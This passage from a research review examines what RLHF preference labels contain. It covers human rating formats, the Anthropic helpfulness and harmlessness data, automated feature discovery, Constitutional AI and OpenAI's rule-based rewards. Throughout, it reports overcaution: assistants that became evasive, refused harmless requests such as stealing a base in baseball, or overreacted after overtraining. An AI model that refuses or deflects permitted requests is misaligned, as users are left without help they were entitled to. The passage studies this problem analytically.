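PRISM also provides some evidence that people recognise specific merits. Before the conversations, participants said how much they cared about seven qualities, including creativity, factual accuracy and safety. Those who cared more about a quality did not reliably reward the text feature chosen to represent it, but they gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. The association averaged 0.93 when Chen, Zheng and Zhu matched each priority with the right quality and −0.06 when they matched it with a wrong one. General approval of the better models would not produce that difference, so the scores contained some information about which merits an answer had.

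All the measured features, along with the model and screen position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores among answers to the same message. Later in the conversations, participants scored two answers from the same model, which is closer to how developers usually collect preference pairs. For these pairs, the feature weights predicted the preferred answer only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

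### When ratings and rankings conflict

The format of the question also affects the label. Bansal and colleagues had some annotators rate individual answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Others saw two answers together and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The two formats produced the same result for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs.

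Most disagreements between the two formats involved a tie. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Each format also had its own 13 annotators, so part of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. To measure that disagreement, Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority choice of three others who used the same format. They agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side declared a tie. Ratings and rankings agree about 63% of the time under the same rule.

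Whether people give ratings or rankings probably still matters. The comparison between the two formats pooled verdicts from three people, which should be steadier than one person's. A single AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, also gave ratings and rankings that differed in 58% of pairs.

The annotators' explanations suggest that they notice different qualities when comparing answers than when rating them separately, but neither format consistently draws attention to faults or to merits. In one case, people comparing two answers side by side preferred the one packed with information and called the other dull. People rating the same answers separately marked down the informative one for being dense and not following the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score. But the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators favored dense answers when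 rating and accurate ones when comparing.

When the formats produced different preferences, the two answers tended to be close in quality, and annotators using the same format also disagreed more. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people settle such cases by favouring one aspect of quality over another, such as accuracy over coherence. Close pairs are also the most likely to end in a tie, as 31% of the human comparisons did. Developers using the standard loss usually discard ties because it requires one answer to be preferred. This removes the evidence that annotators considered those answers equally good, and leaves the reward model with less data on the close comparisons that the complaint about RLHF concerns.

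The feedback format also affected the trained system. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, the ranking-based selection had a win rate of 45.1% and the rating-based one 39.2%, against 33.9% for a random answer from Alpaca. When people rated the answers separately instead, the advantage of rankings disappeared. Each reward model did relatively well when the evaluators used its own format, so neither was better in general.

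### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a label records some preference, however it arose. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Political scientists call answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which are real judgments that people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and which may therefore change with the wording. They also include categories for measurement failures, such as misreading the task, and for genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

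To find unstable labels, the researchers looked for cases where the same person judged very similar material more than once. In PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. In 44 of those 136, the message, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

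Those 44 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. A simpler explanation for some of them is that PRISM participants scored each answer next to others, so a greeting might get 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer one. The scores would then change even though the person's preferences between answers stayed the same.

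The second dataset, PluriHarms, bears more directly on faults, because its annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed seven pairs of similar prompts judged by 100 people. For the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, while 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

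Annotators with below-median inconsistency scored harm about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the inconsistent annotators raised the average harm score and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so unreliable labels had made the group's verdicts in this dataset more permissive. If the same holds for the labels used in training, screening out careless or wavering annotators would make a reward model stricter about harm.

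Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators were judging prompts rather than answers, so the 18.6% is not a share of preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which rules out easy screening.

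### Do people agree more about faults?

The complaint about RLHF depends heavily on the idea that people agree about faults but not about merits. If so, labels based on faults would reinforce one another across thousands of pairs, while labels based on merits would partly cancel out. The available figures cover several kinds of judgment but use different measures.

| Judgment | Measure | Result | Source |
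|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text refuse a reasonable request? | Agreement between annotators (AC1) | 0.94 | Hosking and colleagues |
| Does the text contain a factual error? | Agreement between annotators (AC1) | 0.64 | Hosking and colleagues |
| Is a text written for another prompt worse? | Share of expected verdicts | Over 97% | Hosking and colleagues |
| How harmful are two equivalent prompts? | Same person's scores within 15 points | 70.8% | Ghafouri and colleagues |
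| Which of two answers is better overall? | One person against the majority of three others | 62.7% | Bansal and colleagues |
| How strong is a model on a named quality? | Correlation between two halves of the raters | 0.35 to 0.83 | Chen, Zheng and Zhu |

Agreement in the table is highest for obvious faults and low for overall preference, which seems to favour the premise. Refusals are probably easy to recognise, but their score of 0.94 is weak evidence of that. AC1 measures agreement adjusted for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and it can be high when nearly all the labels are the same. In the second experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked 3.5% of ordinary answers as refusals. Two annotators who ignored the text and marked refusals at random at that rate would reach an AC1 of about 0.93, because they would nearly always agree that an answer was not a refusal.

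Faults also vary widely. Annotators have to look up a date to know that it is wrong, which helps explain why they agreed less on factual errors. Safety guidelines treat harm as a fault, and the reactor scores of 100 and 0, both from one person, were judgments of harm.

The figures for merits come from groups rather than individuals. Chen, Zheng and Zhu split PRISM's participants into two random halves and compared how each half perceived the 21 models on qualities such as creativity and helpfulness. The correlations ranged from moderate to high, depending on the quality. Two annotators judging the same pair would agree less, because averaging over hundreds of people hides individual disagreement. Still, the correlations show that judgments of merit are not only private taste, since the two halves' averages would not have matched if they were.

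A direct test would have the same people mark faults and merits in the same answers, with both about equally common and equally large. None of these studies did that. The closest evidence is Bansal and colleagues' finding that people agree more when the gap in quality is wide. This could make people seem better at recognising faults than merits even if they are not, because a broken answer is usually much worse than an acceptable one, while an excellent answer may be only slightly better. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers combines pairs with wide and narrow gaps. As models make fewer serious mistakes, a larger share of pairs should be close in quality, and agreement should fall even if people recognise merits as well as faults.

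## What annotation guidelines ask for and what the data contain

A preference label records which of two answers an annotator chose when judging them by a particular criterion. The same pair can get opposite labels depending on whether the annotator has to pick the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. If neither answer is witty, the label can't show that people value wit. The guidelines and the choice of answers therefore limit what a reward model can learn, however good the annotators are.

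### Anthropic's two tasks

Anthropic's 2022 collection shows the effect of the question crowdworkers are asked, because its helpfulness and harmlessness tasks used nearly the same interface with opposite instructions. In both, the conversation continued from the answer the crowdworker picked. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on. Conversations in the harmlessness task, which Bai and colleagues call red-teaming, got worse because crowdworkers were trying to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer each time.

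Bai and colleagues largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than their labels, and about 20 of the most prolific workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The helpfulness task came with written advice, most of it about faults. It warned against invented facts, websites and statistics, against assistants that pretend to look something up, and against needless chatter. But one worked example also ranked two acceptable answers to a user who asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The guideline called a made-up price of $317 terrible. It called "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" a good response, but less helpful than one that admits the same limit, suggests a search engine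 and adds that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars. Annotators who followed this example would prefer an answer that tries to help over one that honestly refuses.

A later message to regular workers suggested requests that only look bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to make it friendly. The aim was to help separate helpfulness from harmlessness, and an overcautious assistant fails on such prompts.

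Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, although their instructions were to distrust links. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This removed pairs of equally bad answers, which workers were supposed to mark near the middle, along with pairs of equally good ones.

### Why the assistants became evasive

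Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well inside it.

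They attribute this to a difference in how easy the goals are to reach. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and to give it the model only has to recognize that the request is harmful, whereas giving good advice takes many more skills.

The method of collection made the problem worse. By the third turn of a red-teaming conversation, the assistant had often already gone along with the request, so the annotator was comparing two harmful replies. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues write that their data "only tells models what *not* to do", whereas they wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

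This is close to the complaint about RLHF, and it comes from the people who built the dataset. But it applies only to the harmlessness half, and they blame the procedure, not comparisons in general. Their explanation is compatible with the one in *Constitutional AI*, that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. An evasive reply is rarely the more harmful of two, so it usually ended up as the preferred answer.

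Later collection widened the gap between the helpfulness and red-teaming halves of the data. The first stage produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. Anthropic then collected another 74,000 helpfulness comparisons using better answers, but only 2,000 more for red-teaming. The reward model could therefore learn finer distinctions from many more strong replies to ordinary requests, but it gained almost no strong replies to harmful ones.

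The KL term's weight of only 0.001 may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues suspected they could have dropped the term altogether, so it did little to stop the policy from drifting toward refusals.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. They also planned to have red-teamers choose the best answer instead of the worst, and advised other developers to do the same. They hadn't started that way because some crowdworkers in early trials became confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply.

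### How far the two goals conflict

A reward model trained on only one half of the Anthropic data does much worse than chance on the other half. If the two halves rewarded unrelated qualities, its accuracy would be near 50%. The much lower accuracy means that some qualities annotators preferred in one half counted against responses in the other, and willingness to engage with the request is an obvious candidate.

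The conflict is much smaller when a reward model is trained on both kinds of data. Bai and colleagues varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Larger models learned both goals better and depended less on the exact proportions. The researchers also raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from one to ten times that of the helpfulness loss. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model can first identify the kind of request and then apply the right standard.

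Adding comparisons of article summaries to the training data did not make large models worse at either task. The conflict therefore seems specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than common to any reward model that has to learn two things.

Adding harmlessness data to the helpfulness data did not make the final assistant less appealing on ordinary requests. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for an assistant trained on helpfulness data alone. Bai and colleagues warn that many of the prompts were easy and few were adversarial.

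### What other developers asked

OpenAI, by contrast, told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. The reward model learned from labels made under the first instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI both fitted reward models to comparisons, but Anthropic's assistant was evasive, while OpenAI reported that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Bai and colleagues say that perhaps the main difference from their own work is that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. The two companies also used different models and prompts, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference in behaviour.

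DeepMind collected data on preferences and rule violations separately for its dialogue agent Sparrow (2022). It wrote 23 rules, including one against claiming a human identity. Some participants chose the best of several answers. Others tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the chance that an answer broke a given rule. Each rule label applies to a single answer, so the labels can show that two answers both broke a rule or that neither did, whereas a comparison from Anthropic's red-teaming task shows only which answer was less harmful.

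In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024), annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia later added direct comparisons of the same answers, with the strength of the preference and a written reason. Researchers can use this combination to study whether answers lose because of faults, which they would have to guess from comparisons alone. For example, they can pick out the pairs in which both answers scored high for correctness and read why annotators preferred one of them.

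A guideline can also require annotators to let faults decide the label, as the one in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* does for critical errors. Labels collected under such a rule would reflect faults more than merits even if the annotators were not themselves inclined to give faults more weight.

### Reading a dataset without a list of suspects

Guidelines describe what developers wanted. Researchers have usually studied what the labels contain by picking a few qualities in advance, such as length, and testing each one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds the qualities automatically and applied it to seven datasets.

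The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the pair differs, but in numbers that a person can't interpret. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a limited set of features. For each dataset, it learns 32 features and uses about four per pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, for example "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgments match the feature's actual values well enough.

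Movva and colleagues do all this without the labels. The result is a list of ways in which the paired answers regularly differ, which they call measurable preferences. They then test which of these features predict the winner after adjusting for length, and call those features expressed preferences.

Datasets that give annotators the same instructions can contain different kinds of comparisons. PRISM and the newer Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four answers expressing diverse values, and these differed mostly in content, such as budget or luxury travel. PRISM can therefore provide evidence on whether people dislike refusals, while Community Alignment provides little.

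The same reasoning applies to blandness. If every answer in a dataset is competent and predictable, annotators cannot express a preference for originality, and a reward model trained on their choices has no examples to learn that preference from. Better annotators would not fix this, because the problem would be in the answers.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. False statements, one of the main kinds of violation, are therefore largely missing from the results. The features also predict choices but may not cause them, and they predict much better on some datasets than on others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted LMArena's labels with a score of 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a trained reward model. On the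 Anthropic data they scored 0.587, against 0.789 for the reward model, so most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset is missing from the list of features.

There is some evidence that the features reflect annotators' real reasons. Annotators for Community Alignment sometimes explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

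### Refusals lose in some datasets and win in others

In the Anthropic data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowers it by the same amount. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises the win rate by 7 points.

These figures compare an answer's predicted chance of winning when it shows a feature more than the other answer does with its chance when it shows the feature less. A 14-point disadvantage means that the answer showing the feature more wins about 43% of pairs and loses 57%, so answers that engage with a harmful request and answers that deflect both still win many comparisons.

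The two losses of 14 points are consistent because the dataset pools ordinary questions, where deflecting loses, with dangerous ones, where engaging loses. Deflection is the more common difference, appearing in 23% of pairs, while engagement with violent or illegal requests appears in 9%. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on this dataset may learn to avoid any expression of uncertainty, which would make the policy overconfident.

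Refusals do far worse on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. A refusal loses 31 points there, which corresponds to winning about 35% of the time. A cautious, noncommittal framing loses 21 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay loses 14. A reward model trained only on these votes would probably produce a policy that answers too many requests.

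Many of those refusals were correct. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found mostly toxic requests, which one model refused and the other often answered unsafely. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The result therefore shows that LMArena's voters dislike refusals in general, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat needless ones.

The researchers then took two public releases, which together held about 240,000 votes before filtering, and reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. They trained the same small reward model separately on the original and the corrected data. With the corrected data, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models in which guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction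 following, did not change noticeably. A small share of the labels had evidently determined how the reward model treated refusals.

The same correction also changed the models' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on LMArena's rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A developer who tunes a model to rise on such a leaderboard has a reason to make it refuse less.

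PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research, shows the opposite pattern. A response loses 34 points for fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing, and 30 for giving practical advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing. These effects are among the largest in the dataset, and the two features appear in 27% and 19% of its pairs, respectively. The description of preference data as mostly a record of violations is accurate for this dataset. But brief replies without explanation also lose 28 points, so a bare refusal would not be an ideal answer.

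Annotators in PRISM wanted responses that engaged but showed some restraint. An informative answer of several sentences gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment. Responses lost 14 points for declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic, but they also lost 8 for asserting definite opinions.

Refusing a reasonable request is a fault because the answer does not do what the user asked, so labels that penalize such refusals are consistent with the claim that preference data mostly record faults. But a reward model that learned from these labels would make the policy refuse less, while critics expect penalties to make it refuse more.

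### Counting rewards and penalties

By a rough count, the full feature lists in Movva and colleagues' 2025 preprint contain 160 features with a reliable description across the seven datasets. Of these, 79 raise the win rate, 73 lower it and 8 leave it unchanged. Only 98 of the 160 have a statistically significant effect.

| Dataset | Raise / lower / no change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
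| Anthropic | 13 / 9 / 2 | Neutral tone without profanity; no harmful advice (+14 each) | Deflecting; engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14 each) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 9 / 7 / 0 | Long, reflective essay style (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| PRISM | 13 / 9 / 1 | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| LMArena | 8 / 13 / 1 | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing (−31) |
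| Community Alignment | 17 / 13 / 1 | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| Reddit | 13 / 10 / 2 | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 6 / 12 / 1 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal response (−34) |

The near-even split is weak evidence, because the sign of a feature depends on how the language model happened to word it. The model had to describe each feature as something one of the two answers does or doesn't do. In the Anthropic data, "doesn't provide actionable harmful or unethical advice" therefore counts as a gain of 14 points, but the same preference could be worded as a 14-point penalty for providing such advice. The 14-point loss on LMArena for avoiding sexual content could likewise be worded as a gain for including it.

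Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence on wording with a different method in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They show a language model one preference pair at a time and ask it for principles that would explain the choice. They then merge similar principles and keep those that help a model predict the labels. The resulting principles do carry information about the labels. When the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. But the prompts that ask for principles influence whether they come out as positive or negative rules, so a count of "do" and "don't" rules would reflect the prompt as much as the annotators.

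Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The older method also missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

Grouping the features by subject avoids the problem of signs. Thirty-six of the 160 features shift the win rate by 14 points or more. Sixteen of these concern whether the answer engages with the request and has enough substance; refusals, hedging and one-word replies lose. Six concern harmful or profane content, which also loses. Five are about formatting, and five about themes such as technology or sustainability. The other four cover fluency, stray commentary, mentions of being an AI and the avoidance of sexual content. Some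 features fit more than one group, and a dataset with many strong features counts for more than one with few. But the strongest features in these datasets concern substance more often than safety.

Substance is still a minimal requirement, and a feature that separates a real answer from a refusal or a single "yes" does not show that annotators can tell a good answer from an excellent one. Few of the 160 features describe anything like insight or elegance, perhaps partly because the researchers told the language model to describe concrete attributes and gave "is helpful" as an example of what to avoid.

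### Formatting, caution and the route to dull answers

Raters prefer structured formatting in every dataset where the answers differ enough in formatting to measure the effect. Structure gains 19 points on LMArena, and writing narrative prose instead of a list loses 48 points on Community Alignment, the largest effect in any of the datasets. A policy that learns this preference will answer most questions with headings and bullet points. Users may well find that monotonous, but it results from a positive preference for structure rather than a penalty for a violation.

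A single reward model also hides disagreement about format. Movva and colleagues estimated preferences for individual annotators on Community Alignment and found that people disagreed about lists and paragraphs more than about any other feature. About 18% preferred paragraphs. A policy trained on the pooled labels would still give these people lists.

Several other results from Community Alignment seem to reflect a preference for conventional responses. Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority gain 17 points, and optimistic framing without social criticism gains 12. Recommending lesser-known places loses 7 points, and a focus on arts and creativity loses 5.

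Another explanation is how the answers were generated. Annotators penalize sustainability more heavily than any other theme in the dataset, by 34 points, although three-quarters of them place themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that the theme was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes to help the environment. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about hosting powered by renewable energy. The model had been instructed to make its answers reflect diverse values, so it sometimes added a theme that the request did not call for. Annotators may have rejected such answers because they were irrelevant, and the same could be true of some of the creative answers.

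A reward model cannot distinguish these reasons unless the data also contain requests where the theme is relevant. It may learn to penalize sustainability, or unusual suggestions, in all responses. This could make responses dull even if the preference was reasonable in every pair.

The preferred tone also depends on who is judging. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge look for the same twelve features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit, where upvotes serve as labels, and on LMArena, but lowered it in the Anthropic data. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets. Opposite preferences for humour or informality may then partly cancel out, leaving a reward model that neither rewards nor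 penalises them.

### Are refusals equally common among winners and losers?

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses in the public version of the Anthropic data, which has about 169,000 pairs. They conclude that refusing does not strongly affect which answer people prefer.

A refusal rate above 70% is hard to believe for this dataset because most of its comparisons come from the helpfulness task, in which people asked for ordinary help. Movva and colleagues found that a feature covering apologies, refusals or pleasantries in place of substance appeared in only 26% of pairs.

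Oprea and Bâra do not explain how their detector recognizes a refusal, but they may have run it on whole conversations instead of final replies. In the public files, each "chosen" or "rejected" entry contains the whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair usually differ only in the assistant's final reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, which fit whole conversations better than single replies, since the final replies in their three sample pairs are all well under 500 characters. If the detector was also run on whole conversations, it would have found most of the same refusals in both entries, and the two refusal rates would be nearly equal whatever people preferred.

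A detector that searches for typical refusal phrases would also raise many false alarms. In one of the sample conversations, a user asks for pranks with a pen, and the assistant lists several and adds "You can't actually do all of these". A search for "can't" would flag this sentence even though the assistant refused nothing. The sentence appears in both the chosen and the rejected entry.

Even with a perfect detector, equal refusal rates among chosen and rejected answers would prove little. They would mean that when only one answer in a pair refused, it was chosen about half the time. In a dataset that pools two opposite tasks, this could happen because refusals are chosen when the request is harmful and rejected when it is ordinary. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of request could learn both patterns, even though they cancel out in the average.

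Oprea and Bâra also gave their best reward model the refusal indicator as an extra input. Its score rose from 0.74 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. This was the smallest gain from any of the four inputs they tried; toxicity scores raised the score to 0.80. The indicator could not have helped much if it was nearly identical for both answers in most pairs. A fair test would apply a validated detector to only the final replies, separate the helpfulness pairs from the harmlessness pairs, and count how often the refusal is preferred when only one of the two answers refuses.

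## Labels from AI judges, constitutions and rubrics

AI judges can replace human annotators in two ways. They can compare pairs of answers to train a reward model, or they can score the policy's answers directly during training. In both cases someone has to write down what the judge should look for. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes rewards focus more on faults, as might be expected because a racist remark is easier to define than wit. AI judges tolerate refusals more than human voters do, but detailed rules have led to fewer needless refusals than human safety labels, and recent rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes.

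### Anthropic's constitution

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all human labels for harm. The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complies with dangerous requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times. For each round, they randomly picked one of 16 instructions, nearly all of which were about finding harmful, offensive or otherwise objectionable content in the answer. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app, then criticised its answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against hacking. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

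This stage consists almost entirely of fault-finding, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. After each revision, reward models trained on human labels scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful. Still, the revised answers rarely ended the conversation, and they usually discussed the subject and explained the objection.

In the next stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chose between them using one of 16 comparison principles. The judge's probability for each answer became the label. Anthropic combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

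Twelve of the 16 comparison principles mention harm, harmlessness or specific offences such as racism, but only three mention helpfulness. Under three principles, at least one of which also mentions helpfulness, the judge should avoid answers that sound preachy, accusatory or overreactive. Several include criteria for good manner, such as being thoughtful or friendly, and under one the judge picks the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. None includes insight or originality as a criterion, and none explicitly rules out evasive answers, so a polite refusal could win under most of them.

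Even so, Anthropic found that the resulting assistant was almost never evasive. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older assistant, trained on human harm labels, said it could not respond, while the new one discussed bias in arrests and sentencing. The answers being compared probably matter more here than the principles. Both answers in each pair came from a model that had learned to engage, so the judge could seldom choose a flat refusal.

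Crowdworkers rated the new assistant as less harmful than the older ones at the same level of helpfulness. But the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant had learned from labels collected without that instruction, which put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had also changed the source of the labels, the criteria and the answers being compared at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the AI judge alone.

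### What overtraining produced

When Anthropic trained the policy for too long against this reward model, it became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. It also told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to such prompts. Repeating these reassurances whatever the user asked is bland, but it doesn't look like the result of a penalty-only reward, which would give no credit for adding comfort to an already harmless answer. The reward model had probably learned to give extra points for warmth, which led the policy to add the same phrases so often.

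Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 rather than a single one. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the policy's answers became more extreme. Anthropic therefore also softened the labels by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The limit keeps training from pushing the scores of two answers ever further apart. If a label gives answer A a 100% chance of being better, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. If the label gives it 60%, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41 points and rises beyond that. The limit applied only to the AI's harmlessness labels, so it probably also weakened them relative to the human helpfulness labels. Anthropic judged these remedies by reading samples and did not measure how much each one contributed.

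### OpenAI's yes-or-no rules

Principles such as "choose the less harmful answer" leave the judge to decide what harm is. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaces them with narrow questions. The paper's policy document sorts requests into three types. The model should briefly refuse some requests, such as a request for malware, decline requests about self-harm with sympathy and encourage the user to seek help, and answer everything else, including harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

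An AI judge then checks between 13 and 18 statements about each answer, depending on the type of request. The researchers call these statements propositions. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it fully meets the request. The judge's probability that a statement is true becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Five further numbers estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five overall grades, from ideal to disallowed. The rules contribute a weighted sum, which is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness data:

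total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

To set the weights w, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as moralising, and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better)).

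The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives bomb-making instructions 3.0 and a polite refusal 1.0. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 3 points, two to close the gap and one to create the lead. If the helpfulness reward model already scores a good answer to a harmless question more than a point above a refusal, the rules don't need to add anything for that pair. The rules therefore correct the ranking mistakes of a particular reward model.

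These propositions form a rubric whose items can be counted. The published rules mark most traits as wanted or unwanted for each type of request. The table counts a trait as unwanted if its absence is marked as wanted.

| Type of request | Wanted traits | Unwanted traits | Direction left to the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse briefly | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Decline with sympathy | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 4 | 8 |

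This rubric lists 28 unwanted traits and 9 wanted ones, yet training with it did not lead to widespread refusals. For harmless requests, the only wanted trait is full compliance, which a refusal lacks. One such criterion can outweigh a dozen prohibitions if its weight is large enough.

### Rules compared with human safety labels

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third used the rules in place of those labels. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

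| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained on human safety labels refused about 15% of harmless requests, including one for the best way to steal a base in baseball. The model trained with rules refused 3% but gave a few more unsafe answers. Its F1 advantage over the helpfulness-only model is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and F1 also weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, where the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, the model trained with rules 96%, and the one trained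 on human labels 99.8%.

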